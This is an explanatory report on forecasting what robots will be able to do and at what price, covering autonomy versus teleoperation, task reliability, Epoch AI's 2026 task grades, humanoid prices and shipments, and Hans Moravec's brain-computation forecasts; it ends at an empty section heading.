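# Forecasting What Robots Will Be Able to Do, and at What Price, in Ten and Twenty Years

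## Robot skill, robot prices and the frontier between them

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings or its own state and acts physically on the world. Robots include vacuum cleaners, warehouse arms, delivery drones and humanoids. People planning factories, care systems or careers have reason to ask what robots will do in ten or twenty years, but many forecasts are too vague to check. For example, "Robots will do the housework by 2036" doesn't specify the chores, the price or the failure rate, so two people who disagree about it may be picturing different machines. A checkable forecast has to specify a skill, a price and a date.

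### The parts of a robot

Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) lists six components of a robot: actuators (motors and grippers), sensors, control systems, structural materials, a power source, and computing fast enough to stop an arm when a person comes near. Four categories are enough for forecasting: body, sensors, computer and control software.

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a household robot from the company Physical Intelligence that shows how a robot's body, cameras and software work together. The robot has a wheeled base, a torso that moves up and down, and two six-jointed arms, each ending in a simple two-jawed gripper. Four cameras look forward, backward and out from each wrist. The control software is a robot foundation model, a large model that engineers train on broad data and then adapt to particular robot tasks. It takes in the camera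 images, the joint positions and an instruction in ordinary words. It first writes a small next step as text, such as "pick up the pillow". It then computes fifty sets of targets per second, each giving positions for the arms, grippers and torso and a speed for the base. Simple controllers drive the motors towards those targets. No separate program plans the path or checks for collisions.

The division matters because software and hardware improve in different ways. A company can install new software on an old robot overnight, but fitting a better hand takes longer.

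### Who or what does the steering

In a survey of robot abilities, the research group Epoch AI counts a robot as autonomous if it perceives its environment, makes decisions and acts without human control. The large majority of industrial robots in use today don't meet this definition. A typical one follows a script to weld the same joint on thousands of car frames. It can be fast and extremely dependable because the factory delivers every frame to the same spot, but if a frame arrives in the wrong place, a purely scripted arm will miss the joint.

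In teleoperation, a person steers the robot from a distance. The San Francisco company Tau Robotics sells home cleaning by humanoid robot to selected applicants for $30 an hour. Its chief executive, Alex Koch, says in ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) that current AI cannot fully control a humanoid, so a person operates the robot from a central location with some help from software. In early December, *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) still described a person operating every robot.

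A service like this tests the robot's body and sensors, but not its ability to control itself. If an operator can wipe a counter through the robot's cameras and grippers, the hardware is good enough for wiping counters and the robot lacks only the control software. This doesn't show how long the software will take to develop, but teleoperation does help develop it. According to the Stanford review, recordings of people steering humanoids are the usual training data for making humanoids autonomous.

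Robots can operate at many levels between full autonomy and full teleoperation. Waymo's taxis drive without anyone at the wheel, but *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), lists three groups of people who support them. Agents take calls from passengers, remote staff can send a car commands, such as to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers left open. One sensible measure of this support would be minutes of human attention per hour of robot work. Tau's figure is at least sixty. Waymo's is above zero but presumably far lower than Tau's.

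### Moving, handling, transfer and reliability

Robots' physical skills include navigation (moving about) and manipulation (handling objects). Dexterity is the part of manipulation that needs fine control of contact, force and grip. Epoch AI finds navigation well ahead of manipulation, with robots already delivering food and inspecting undersea pipes commercially while most handling tasks remain in the laboratory. Navigation is easier mostly because it tolerates larger errors. A robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Navigation also doesn't require managing contact forces, and navigation skills learned in simulation transfer more reliably to the real world.

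Transfer is doing a task with objects or in places that were not in the training data. Demonstrations often don't show it. Physical Intelligence filmed a robot unlocking a door and a lockbox with a key, but Epoch AI noticed that the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had been trained on those very locks. A fair test of transfer needs a comparison. Black and colleagues trained versions of their model on data from 3 to 104 locations, tested them in mock homes outside that data, and compared the results with those of a control model that had trained on the test homes. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as the control. A new house is only one kind of novelty, though. Epoch AI points out that nobody has compared how such robots handle a nearly full dishwasher and a nearly empty one, or dried food and fresh.

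Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed without human help, so it depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose tidying a room means putting away twenty things, and the robot handles each correctly 97% of the time, independently of the others. It would finish the room without a mistake in 54% of attempts (0.97^20). To finish nine rooms in ten, it would need to handle each object correctly about 99.5% of the time. Retries would raise the share of rooms it finishes, but they take time and only help when a mistake can be undone, as with a dropped sock but not a broken lamp.

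### The capability-cost frontier

The price P(task, setting, reliability, date) is the lowest at which, on that date, some robot does the task in that setting, at least that reliably, with nobody steering it. P is infinite if no robot that anyone can obtain meets these conditions. The task description should also limit how slow the robot can be; Epoch AI, for example, allows a laundry robot to be ten times slower than a person.

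The capability-cost frontier is the set of these lowest prices across all tasks. For any given price, it shows the widest set of tasks that any robot available at that price can do at the stated reliability.

By definition, raising the required reliability or widening the setting from one familiar bedroom to any bedroom can never lower P, because every robot that passes the harder test also passes the easier one. P usually falls over time, but it can rise if parts run short or makers withdraw a model.

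Epoch AI's prices for underwater inspection robots show how the frontier depends on the task. A small autonomous submarine called Hydrus costs $45,000, while its competitors cost over $1 million. For any inspection that all of them can do, the frontier is at $45,000 or below. But Hydrus only works down to 300 metres and for about two hours, so a million-dollar machine may well be the frontier for deeper or longer inspections.

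A single number cannot capture a robot's skill, because robots are good at different tasks. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, once an employee has brought it to the right place. Physical Intelligence's robot makes beds, though often only after a failed first try, and would be a poor choice for unloading a lorry. Neither can be ranked as more capable overall. If two robots cost the same and each does something the other cannot, both can be on the frontier, which is therefore a surface over many tasks. A single line on a chart shows one slice of that surface, chosen by the person who drew the chart.

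Households mostly want one machine for many chores, and a set of chores has its own price. Getting the laundry folded and the beds made costs at least as much as the more expensive of the two skills alone, and at most as much as buying a separate robot for each. Compared with buying two specialist robots, a general-purpose robot can therefore save at most the price of the cheaper one.

The definition also helps in judging videos of robots. Ken Goldberg, an engineering professor at UC Berkeley, told ABC News that a viewer cannot know whether a clip has been sped up, whether a person is working behind the scenes, or whether the makers arranged the room so that the robot succeeded that one time. The viewer therefore lacks the speed, autonomy, setting and reliability that the definition requires.

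### Four dates that forecasts run together

A prediction that robots will "have" a skill by some year might refer to any of four events. The first laboratory demonstration happens when a robot does the task at a stated reliability, even if nobody sells the machine. The first product arrives when a robot that can do the task goes on sale at any price. An affordable product exists once the price drops below a sum that the forecaster should name. Use is widespread when a stated share of the people who could use the robot actually do, which depends on factories, repair services, the law and habit as well as price.

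In January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions that separated most of these. For a robot that can get around "just about any US home", with its steps and clutter, he predicted a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. Each date is a lower bound, so readers who quote "2035" as the date he expected are misreading him.

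Widespread use can come later still. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, blames many bad predictions on people jumping from one time scale to another, and his main hardware example is the driverless car. He first heard a talk about one running on a freeway near Munich in 1987. In 2026 Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny number compared with how many cars the city has.

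The delay between a laboratory demonstration and deployment can be much shorter than forty years if suitable hardware is already in use. In 2018, Brooks allowed only two years between a laboratory demonstration of a good conversational agent and its deployment, because millions of people already had suitable speakers at home. Similarly, if companies sell many capable robots that are at first teleoperated, a later advance in software could be downloaded to all of them. People disagree about whether the hardware of robots now on sale is good enough for that.

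### One example: an unfamiliar bedroom

In Epoch AI's version of the task, the robot puts dirty clothes in a laundry bag, books and toys in drawers, and pillows back on the bed, and it makes a bed that someone has slept in. A person may tell it where things belong, and it doesn't have to sweep. Here we add the condition that none of the training data came from the home.

On a lenient reading, the laboratory demonstration came in April 2025, when Black and colleagues had robots clean bedrooms and kitchens in three real homes that were new to the model. It was the first time a robot system trained end to end had done such long jobs in entirely new homes. But they scored the share of steps completed, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%. Epoch AI rates bedroom tidying "validated in lab", the middle of five grades that run from early research to production deployment.

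In September 2026 the humanoid maker Figure ran a stricter test of its Helix 2.5 model. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, and only whole tasks counted. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports 56% success, against 9% for a version without Figure's pretraining data on human behaviour. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, counts 237 successes in 420 trials, with no teleoperation and no data from the homes beforehand. Figure's founder Adcock (2026) wrote that the company had rented these houses for the test, and rentals may be much easier than messy, lived-in homes. The laboratory date at 90% reliability has therefore probably not arrived.

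Two months before Figure's trials, Brooks wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated a robot that could get around almost any American home. The 2025 Physical Intelligence result is consistent with this, because Brooks was describing navigation through a whole house, including steps, and Physical Intelligence demonstrated a wheeled robot working inside a room.

1X's humanoid NEO is on sale for $20,000, but it does not count as the first autonomous product because it works under an operator in a virtual-reality headset, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). Its hands have touch sensing and force control, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judges that the machine still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. No robot at any price yet appears able to do the bedroom task autonomously nine times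 in ten, so P for that task still looks infinite.

Epoch AI suggests that a robot able to fold laundry and clean with over 90% reliability would find a large market even at around $20,000, because a household that pays $175 for a weekly cleaner would recover the money in about two years. That makes it affordable for people who already employ cleaners. *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700* (Ghoshal, 2026) describes a much cheaper robot, the Nori A3, priced at $1,688. Its owner has to teach it the chores, so the price covers only the body, and we can infer little from it about P for a tidy bedroom.

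Widespread use, say by one household in ten, is further off still. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites Counterpoint Research's count of just over 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first three quarters of 2026, with theme parks, shops and public venues behind most of the latest growth. Robots with a narrow skill can spread much sooner. Although its cleaning robots cannot pick up a sock, one company that Brooks co-founded has put 55 million of them into homes.

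### The question for 2036 and 2046

The cost of an hour of a robot's work depends on how long the robot lasts, how fast it works and how much human help it needs, as well as on its purchase price. Tau's humanoids cost $50,000 each to make, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026), but households pay $30 an hour for the work instead of buying a robot.

The question for 2036 and 2046 is therefore what P will be at each date for a named task, done at a stated reliability in a place the robot has not seen, with nobody steering. For the bedroom at nine successes in ten, the answer is a probability distribution over prices, including some probability that no such robot will be for sale. The same question applies to the insect-like machine at the price of a toy and to the one that approaches human skill, and there is no reason to expect the answers to change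 together.

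## What robots can do at each price in 2026

No robot on sale can reliably tidy an unfamiliar bedroom, but companies already pay for robots to do many other jobs. In February 2026 Epoch AI graded robots on fourteen tasks in industry, homes and navigation. For each task it picked the best robot of any shape, such as an arm, a drone or a humanoid, and assessed its success rate, speed, cost and ability to handle new objects and places.

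### Fourteen tasks and five grades

| Grade | What robots have done | Tasks at this grade, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task | Cooking simple meals; assembling IKEA furniture |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC case; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
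| Validated in lab | Most of the task in controlled conditions, with reasonable reliability | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Real work in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a large building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial work of proven value that meets the field's safety and quality standards | Picking and placing varied goods; inspecting and surveying under water |

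Warehouse picking is the only handling task in the top grade. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, takes goods from storage pods and stows them in compartments. It handles books, bottles and easily crushed items such as a bag of sweets. It works at close to human speed and calls for a person in the rare cases it cannot manage. Based on interviews with roboticists, Epoch AI estimates that warehouse robots like this are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. Published failure counts would be better evidence, since a person has to step in ten times as often at 99% as at 99.9%.

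Parcel sorting is a little less advanced. In an hour-long uncut video, Figure's humanoid turned boxes over and spread out plastic packages so that a scanner could read their barcodes. Figure claimed 95% accuracy, and the robot worked at about a quarter of an average worker's speed.

Precise factory work gets lower grades. In one laboratory test, a robot plugged in four kinds of rigid connector without failing, but took 27 seconds for each. The battery maker CATL reports that its humanoids can plug connectors on flexible cables, which twist and sag, into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. Cable work still gets the second-lowest grade because Epoch AI's task is to wire up a computer inside its case, where space is tight and the view is poor, and no robot has attempted that. Furniture assembly is further off. In the closest attempt, a robot at Berkeley positions one type of plank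 and a person drives in all the screws.

The grades therefore depend a good deal on how Epoch AI worded each task, and laundry is another example. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help and got 99.4% of them right. In commercial use, DYNA's robot folded over 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. Clothes are harder because they vary more. Physical Intelligence reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on jeans, and a T-shirt that starts inside out takes a robot about twenty times as long as it takes a person. Epoch AI grades the task "validated in lab" because it covers a whole basket of laundry. For towels alone, DYNA's results would justify at least "pilot deployment".

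Robots have done many individual kitchen jobs, but no robot has done them all. Figure's robot loads and unloads a dishwasher, adds the detergent and starts the cycle. It is only about 40% slower than a person, but it doesn't handle knives and forks. Physical Intelligence's robot wipes surfaces and cleans a greasy pan. Robots are least capable at cooking. Chefs use a pair of robotic arms called Zippy to cook meat, but people peel and cut the ingredients first. Apart from single-purpose appliances, no robot has made pasta or a salad. Cooking is also difficult because many mistakes can't be undone, whereas a robot can refold a badly folded towel.

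All three navigation tasks are in the top two grades. Autonomous wheelchairs carry passengers between floors at Narita Airport, though possibly along fixed routes. Wheeled robots deliver for Uber Eats in parts of Japan, and Zipline's drones deliver in Dallas. Food delivery rates only as a pilot because each service keeps to a small zone, and the wheeled robots occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road. Thousands of driverless haul trucks from Caterpillar and Komatsu work in mines, away from the public.

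Handling robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than a person, according to Epoch AI, although the napkin folder works at about 60% of human speed. Working 20 hours a day, which Epoch AI argues can make up for this, does so only partly. In 20 hours, a robot at a third of human speed does as much as a person does in just under seven hours, and one at a tenth of human speed does as much as a person does in two. Speed matters less at home, where the owner can go out and leave the robot working.

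One of these judgements is now out of date. In February, Epoch AI saw no indication that Figure's tidying robot could work in new places, but Figure's September trial in unfamiliar homes is good evidence that it can. The grade for bedrooms stays the same because the robot still fails at nearly half its jobs, too many for it to count as a pilot service. In August, the official Chinese newspaper People's Daily similarly described "housekeeper" and "caregiver" robots as "still in the pilot and validation phase", according to ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026).

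### A price list

Each grade describes the best robot at any price, so it doesn't tell a buyer what a given sum will get. Epoch AI gives February prices for many of the robots it covers, and other sources fill some gaps. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) puts the cheapest quadrupeds, which are four-legged and roughly dog-shaped, at about $1,600. Chinese makers have cut quadruped prices to more than 90% below Boston Dynamics'. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of a robotics newsletter, lists the 1.8-metre Unitree H2 humanoid at $29,900. Mielnik (2026) reported in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that 1X's NEO would reach American homes at the end of 2026. Buyers can pay $20,000 at once or $499 a month, which comes to about the same sum after 40 months.

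| Robot | Price | What it does with nobody steering | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | Typically a few hundred dollars | Cleans floors | In tens of millions of homes |
| Entry-level quadruped | About $1,600 | Walks, including over rough ground | On sale; inspection and security drive demand for quadrupeds in general |
| Unitree G1 (humanoid) | $13,500 | Waters plants, with spills on the leaves and the floor | On sale; Unitree's robots go mainly to shows and research |
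| 1X NEO (humanoid) | $20,000, or $499 a month | No household chore reliably | On sale, with operators steering it |
| Flyability Elios 3 (drone) | $29,000 | Inspects and maps boilers, mine shafts and caves | On sale for industrial inspection |
| Unitree H2 (humanoid) | $29,900 | Walks; runs for about three hours on a charge | On sale; same main buyers as the G1 |
| Hydrus (submarine) | $45,000 | Films pipes and seabed down to 300 metres | In commercial use for several years |
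| Figure 03 (humanoid) | About $130,000 | Folds towels and tidies rooms, with frequent failures | In home trials |
| Boston Dynamics Stretch (mobile arm) | $300,000 to $500,000 (estimate) | Unloads heavy boxes, apparently faster than people | In commercial use in warehouses |

Price is a poor guide to what these robots can do. The Elios drone and the H2 cost within $1,000 of each other. The drone surveys the inside of a boiler, where a person would be in danger. Unitree promoted the H2-X, a new variant of the H2, with a video in which it lifts a car off a trapped victim. *Media Monitor* notes that the video never shows whether an operator was controlling the robot.

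The frontier is therefore quite different from the list. NEO, for example, does not yet lower P for any household chore. A household with $20,000 to spend on autonomous help would do best today to buy a robot vacuum and a robot lawn mower, which together cost less than half that amount.

### Why price is a poor guide to skill

Part of the reason is specialisation. Stretch costs more than twenty times as much as a G1 because it has to lift heavy boxes all day. It doesn't need most of the skills that people want from a household robot. The price of a specialised robot depends on how much force, reach or endurance the job takes, and even a simple job can need a lot of all three. Vacuuming needs very little of any of them, so a robot built for it can be cheap but can't do anything else.

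With humanoids, the buyer mostly pays for a body, and its skills depend on whose software it runs. The G1 in the plant-watering video is made by Unitree, but another Chinese company, MindOn, taught it to water plants. If MindOn's next version keeps the water off the leaves, the same $13,500 robot will be more capable. A more elaborate body doesn't guarantee more skill either. Physical Intelligence's robot makes beds with plain two-jawed grippers, while many robots with more elaborate hands can't make a bed.

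The prices are also not directly comparable. The H2's is a list price, Stretch's is an outside estimate, and NEO's includes the labour of human operators for as long as 1X supplies them.

### Who buys humanoids

Most buyers so far have not bought humanoids for the work they do, so a humanoid that does little work does not have to be very cheap. The market researcher IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to ifeng's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). They were worth over $740 million, or about $30,000 each. Research and education, performances, and government centres that use robots to collect training data took 69% of them. That share was 83.8% in 2025, so the market is broadening, but fewer than 8,000 robots went to all other uses. Universities want robots that students can program and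 theme parks want robots that can dance, so neither has much reason to pay more for a robot that is better at folding clothes.

These counts are rough. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three other counts for the same six months: 19,100 worldwide, more than 22,000 worldwide, and more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. IDC counts just over 8,600 from the largest maker, AgiBot (Gasgoo, *IDC*, 2026), but AgiBot's own figure is 9,700 (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

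Shipments are also a poor measure of how many robots are working. Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand company LinkerBot, estimated that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but that only a few thousand were working. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) sets that estimate beside the accounts of Agility Robotics, the humanoid maker with the longest commercial record. Agility joined the Nasdaq stock exchange in November at a valuation of $2.5 billion. In the first half of the year it had taken in $174,362 and sold no robots. It had three robots at its flagship customer, commitments from nine facilities, and a $300 million order from a single related party for 1,000 robots due to ship in 2027. If the order covers only the robots, each costs $300,000, about the price of a Stretch.

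Unitree is in a healthier position. Its third-quarter revenue was 665 million yuan, up 70% from a year earlier. But Caixin's *宇树发布上市后首份财报* (2026) reports that Unitree's robots are used mainly for shows and research and have not yet reached production lines at scale. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said in August that factories could not yet adopt humanoids widely, and the company's shares opened about 15% lower. Hu's *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%* (2026) reports that Wang has also called current use exploratory, mostly pilots at companies that want more automation.

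Humanoid deliveries may increase. Webindia123's *China's humanoid robot investment set to accelerate* (2026), citing a Morgan Stanley study, reports that UBTECH was aiming to deliver around 4,000 industrial and commercial humanoids in 2026 and another 1,500 to 2,000 for households. Tesla has begun making its first production-quality Optimus humanoids in Fremont. Morgan Stanley expects small-scale commercial use in selected tasks in 2027. But a delivery target is weak evidence of useful work, and Morgan Stanley suggests watching repeat orders and productive hours.

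Morgan Stanley's survey of companies gives some idea of whether repeat orders will come. In Eastmoney's *摩根士丹利发布最新人形机器人调查* (2026), 64% of the companies said they might adopt humanoids within three years, up from 62% in 2025. But their expected adoption dates had slipped by about a year, and only 18% of potential adopters were satisfied with how humanoids perform, down five points. Humanoids almost certainly improved over that year, so the most likely explanation is that more companies had looked closely at what a humanoid would do on their own premises and what it would cost.

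Some humanoids are already reaching homes, but not to do housework. IDC found makers selling small, cheap ones online in China as companions and teaching aids for children. Full-sized household helpers are still mostly available only for pre-order. The New York start-up Tuesday Labs takes a $200 deposit towards Voxel, a two-legged robot that it expects to sell for $20,000. Deliveries will start in 2028 at the earliest, and the design still needs a major overhaul.

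### Legs ahead of hands, warehouses ahead of homes

Humanoids have improved fastest at running. At Beijing's first half-marathon for robots, in 2025, operators had to guide the robots the whole way. *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (Yan, 2026) reports that only six teams finished, all in more than two and a half hours. On April 19, 2026, a robot from the phone maker Honor won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, navigating by itself. It averaged about 25 km/h, three times as fast as the 2025 winner, and finished nearly seven minutes faster than the human world record. Fortune's *Humanoid robot runs faster than any person ever has* (2026) reports that about 40% of the robots in that race ran autonomously.

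Another Honor robot finished first, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but a person was steering it remotely, and the scoring rules gave the title to the autonomous one. The remotely steered robot was about 4% faster, a rough comparison of human and automatic control on a marked road.

The winner hit a barricade on the last stretch and fell, and people helped it up, according to Smithsonian magazine. If reliability means finishing without human help, the winning run failed. In August, a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58, but it also fell, hitting the padded barrier at the finish with sparks coming from its waist. Dennis Hong, who teaches mechanical engineering at UCLA, called the sprint a significant milestone but told ABC News that the harder questions are whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes.

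Robot hands are much further behind. In Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, Ken Goldberg says that humanoids can run and do backflips but still can't tie a sneaker or chop vegetables. Other kinds of robot have begun to handle shoelaces. ByteDance's robot threads laces through eyelets with 83% success, and Google DeepMind's completed an easy version of a lacing task 70% of the time and a messy version 40%. Both robots were four or five times slower than a person, and neither company showed its robot working on unfamiliar shoes.

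The setting matters about as much as the skill. A warehouse can arrange its shelves, lighting and containers to suit the robot and keep them the same for years, and Amazon keeps people out of the area where Vulcan works. Households buy new pans and move the sofa, and owners won't want to retrain a robot after each change. How dangerous a place is to people hardly matters. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter flew itself 72 times on Mars, and a Unitree humanoid walked through snow for several hours at −47°C.

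In 2026 a robot can be worth its price if either the skill it needs or the setting it works in is easy enough. The robots that have succeeded in homes, such as vacuums and lawn mowers, move about but pick nothing up, so they can work in a home that changes. Warehouse arms do pick things up, but in a place that stays the same. Most of the chores people want done at home combine a hard skill with a hard setting, and $130,000 does not yet buy a robot that does them dependably.

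## Comparing robots with insects, mice and humans

The oldest systematic way to forecast robot skill compares a robot's computer with an animal's nervous system. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that the best robots of the day cost as much as houses and had computers just powerful enough to simulate an insect's nervous system. Few businesses could profit from them, apart from factories that painted and welded cars or assembled electronics. Moravec expected computers to keep getting cheaper and robots to reach the level of a reptile, a small mammal, a monkey and a human in turn, at about one level per decade.

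The method needs only the weight of an animal's brain and the trend in computer prices. If it works, a forecaster can use it to predict when robots will have a skill that nobody yet knows how to program.

### From a retina to a brain

The argument has four premises. Robots gain skill as their computers approach the computing power of an animal's nervous system. The retina shows how much computing power it takes to match a gram of nervous tissue. The computing power a dollar buys grows at a rate forecasters can project. Finally, once suitable computers are cheap, engineers will work out the software.

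Moravec measured computing power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), where an instruction is a small step such as adding two ten-digit numbers. To convert brain tissue into MIPS, he used the retina, because biologists understand its circuits well and robot vision programs do a similar job. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) explains that a human retina checks about a million small patches of the image for edges or movement ten times a second. An efficient program needs about 100 instructions per check, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. *Rise of the Robots* (Moravec, Scientific American, 2008) puts the tissue that does this work at 0.02 grams, which gives 50,000 MIPS per gram.

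In *Robots, After All* (2003), Moravec applied this rate to whole brains. A guppy's 0.01-gram brain comes to 500 MIPS (0.01 × 50,000), about half the speed of a good personal computer at the time. A human's 1,500-gram brain comes to 75 million MIPS, which he rounded up to 100 million. His 1991 estimate was only 10 million, because he multiplied the retina's figure by 10,000 instead of 75,000.

Moravec's evidence that skill tracks computing power came mostly from history. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) wrote that computers became far cheaper between the 1960s and 1990, but AI researchers' budgets fell just as fast. Researchers went from $10 million machines to $10,000 workstations, and their programs stayed at about 1 MIPS for three decades. In 1980 a wheeled robot called the Stanford Cart still took five hours to cross 30 metres of obstacles. Then budgets stopped falling and researchers'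 computers got faster. In 1995 a vehicle with a 25 MIPS laptop crossed the United States, driving itself more than 95% of the time.

Moravec also used chess to support his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak evidence, because nobody had measured that fraction and one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

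### The schedules

Moravec revised his dates several times. The table compares his 1991 dates with those in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) and in the 2003 and 2008 articles. In the 2003 article, he gave the dates for mouse, monkey and human as "about 30", "about 40" and "within 50" years.

| Level | 1991 | December 2000 | 2003 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reptile | 2000–2010; 1,000 MIPS | By 2010; 5,000 MIPS | By 2020; 10,000 MIPS | By 2010; 20,000 MIPS |
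| Mouse or other small mammal | 2010–2020 | No date; 100,000 MIPS | About 2033; 300,000 MIPS | No date; 100,000 MIPS |
| Monkey | 2020–2030 | No date; 5 million MIPS | About 2043; 10 million MIPS | No date; 5 million MIPS |
| Human | 2030–2040; 10 million MIPS | Hardware by 2020–2030; 100 million MIPS | By 2053; 300 million MIPS | By 2040; 100 million MIPS |

Moravec's date for human-level robots moved surprisingly little in seventeen years, but his date for reptile-level robots was less stable. *Robots* (Moravec, 2000), a talk given two months before the December 2000 article, put lizard-scale robots at 2020. His forecast therefore went from 2020 to 2010, back to 2020, and then to 2010 again when that was only two years away. Meanwhile, the computing power he thought a reptile needed rose twentyfold.

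Reptile level is also the one readers can now check. Moravec meant a person-sized robot that owners could program for almost any simple chore. His examples in 2008 were vacuuming, dusting, delivering packages and taking out the garbage. In February 2026, Epoch AI still gave taking out the garbage its second-lowest grade.

The computing power that Moravec equated with an insect's changed even more than the dates did. In 1991 he compared robot computers of about 1 MIPS to insects and called 1,000 MIPS the brainpower of a reptile. He later compared the personal computers of 1999 to insects, and then those of 2003, which ran at about 1,000 MIPS. In 2008, when a desktop computer managed 10,000 MIPS, he still wrote that computers were only powerful enough to function like insect nervous systems.

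Insects differ, so some of this variation is reasonable. Moravec also used a conversion rate of 0.001 MIPS per neuron, which puts a housefly with 100,000 neurons at 100 MIPS. A honeybee has roughly a million neurons in a brain of about a milligram, which works out to 1,000 MIPS by neurons but only 50 by weight. Anything between 50 and 1,000 MIPS might therefore count as an insect. But a range of 1 to 10,000 MIPS covers more than thirteen doublings of computer speed, which makes the label far too broad to be useful in a forecast.

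### How far to trust the retina

The journal that published Moravec's 1998 estimate also published replies, including ones by Anders Sandberg and Hanson (1998, *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*). Sandberg doubted that the retina was a fair sample of the brain, because the retina is a flat, repetitive, highly optimised sheet, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do more computing in the same volume.

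Sandberg preferred to count neurons. By his figures, the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. If the retina is worth 1,000 MIPS, those ratios give 1 to 10 million MIPS for the brain, so Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS would be 10 to 100 times too large. Sandberg mistakenly concluded that it might be 10 to 100 times too small.

Another of Sandberg's calculations does support a higher figure. He grouped the neurons of the cortex into about 100 million columns, each linked to 1% of the others, which makes 10^14 links. At 100 signals per second on each link and one instruction per signal, the brain needs 10^16 instructions a second, or 10 billion MIPS. Moravec replied that counting signals exaggerates the useful work, because only the final result of a computation matters, not the switching along the way. He also defended using weight rather than neuron count,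 arguing that evolution can as easily build two small neurons as one large one. He accepted that the retina might be either more or less efficient than the rest of the brain.

These estimates run from 1 million to 10 billion MIPS, a ten-thousandfold range. If computing per dollar doubles every year, as Moravec assumed, human-level hardware arrives thirteen years later under the highest estimate than under the lowest. If it doubles more slowly, the gap is longer.

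### A robot's computer in 2026

In 1998 Moravec predicted that cheap computers with human-level power would be available in the 2020s. He suggested they would make economic sense at $1,000, or about $2,000 in today's money.

Jetson Thor, which NVIDIA designed to go inside robots, is a good machine to check this against. *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) gives its speed as 517 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. (The advertised figure of 2,070 trillion is for 4-bit numbers and a shortcut that skips zeros.) Thor's 8-bit speed is about five times the 100 trillion instructions a second that Moravec estimates for the human brain, but an 8-bit operation does less than adding two ten-digit numbers, which takes about 33 bits. Epoch AI compares chips by multiplying operations by bits. On that measure Thor and Moravec's brain are roughly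 equal, at about 4,100 trillion and 3,300 trillion.

Other parts of the same computer rank much lower on the animal scale. Thor reaches its top speed only when doing the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Ordinary programs run on its 14 general-purpose cores, which would manage perhaps 36,000 to 150,000 MIPS, between Moravec's estimates for a lizard and a mouse. Moravec also estimated that the human brain stores 100 million megabytes, at one byte for each connection between neurons. Thor has 128,000 megabytes of memory, almost 800 times less. It can read all of its memory only about twice a second, so a robot that has to react faster needs a smaller model, or one that uses only part of its memory at each step.

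The Thor developer kit cost $3,499 at launch in August 2025. NVIDIA's *Jetson Thor Developer Kit* now lists it at $5,499, almost three times Moravec's inflation-adjusted target. With three years of the decade still to go, his forecast from 27 years earlier is impressive on speed and not far off on price, but badly wrong on memory.

Cheaper computers are also approaching his figure. According to JetsonHacks (2026), NVIDIA's next entry-level robot computer, due in the first half of 2027, will do 78 trillion operations a second with 8 gigabytes of memory. The current entry-level kit costs $399. If operations per second were what mattered, an inexpensive robot would soon have most of the capacity of a human brain.

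### Computing per dollar

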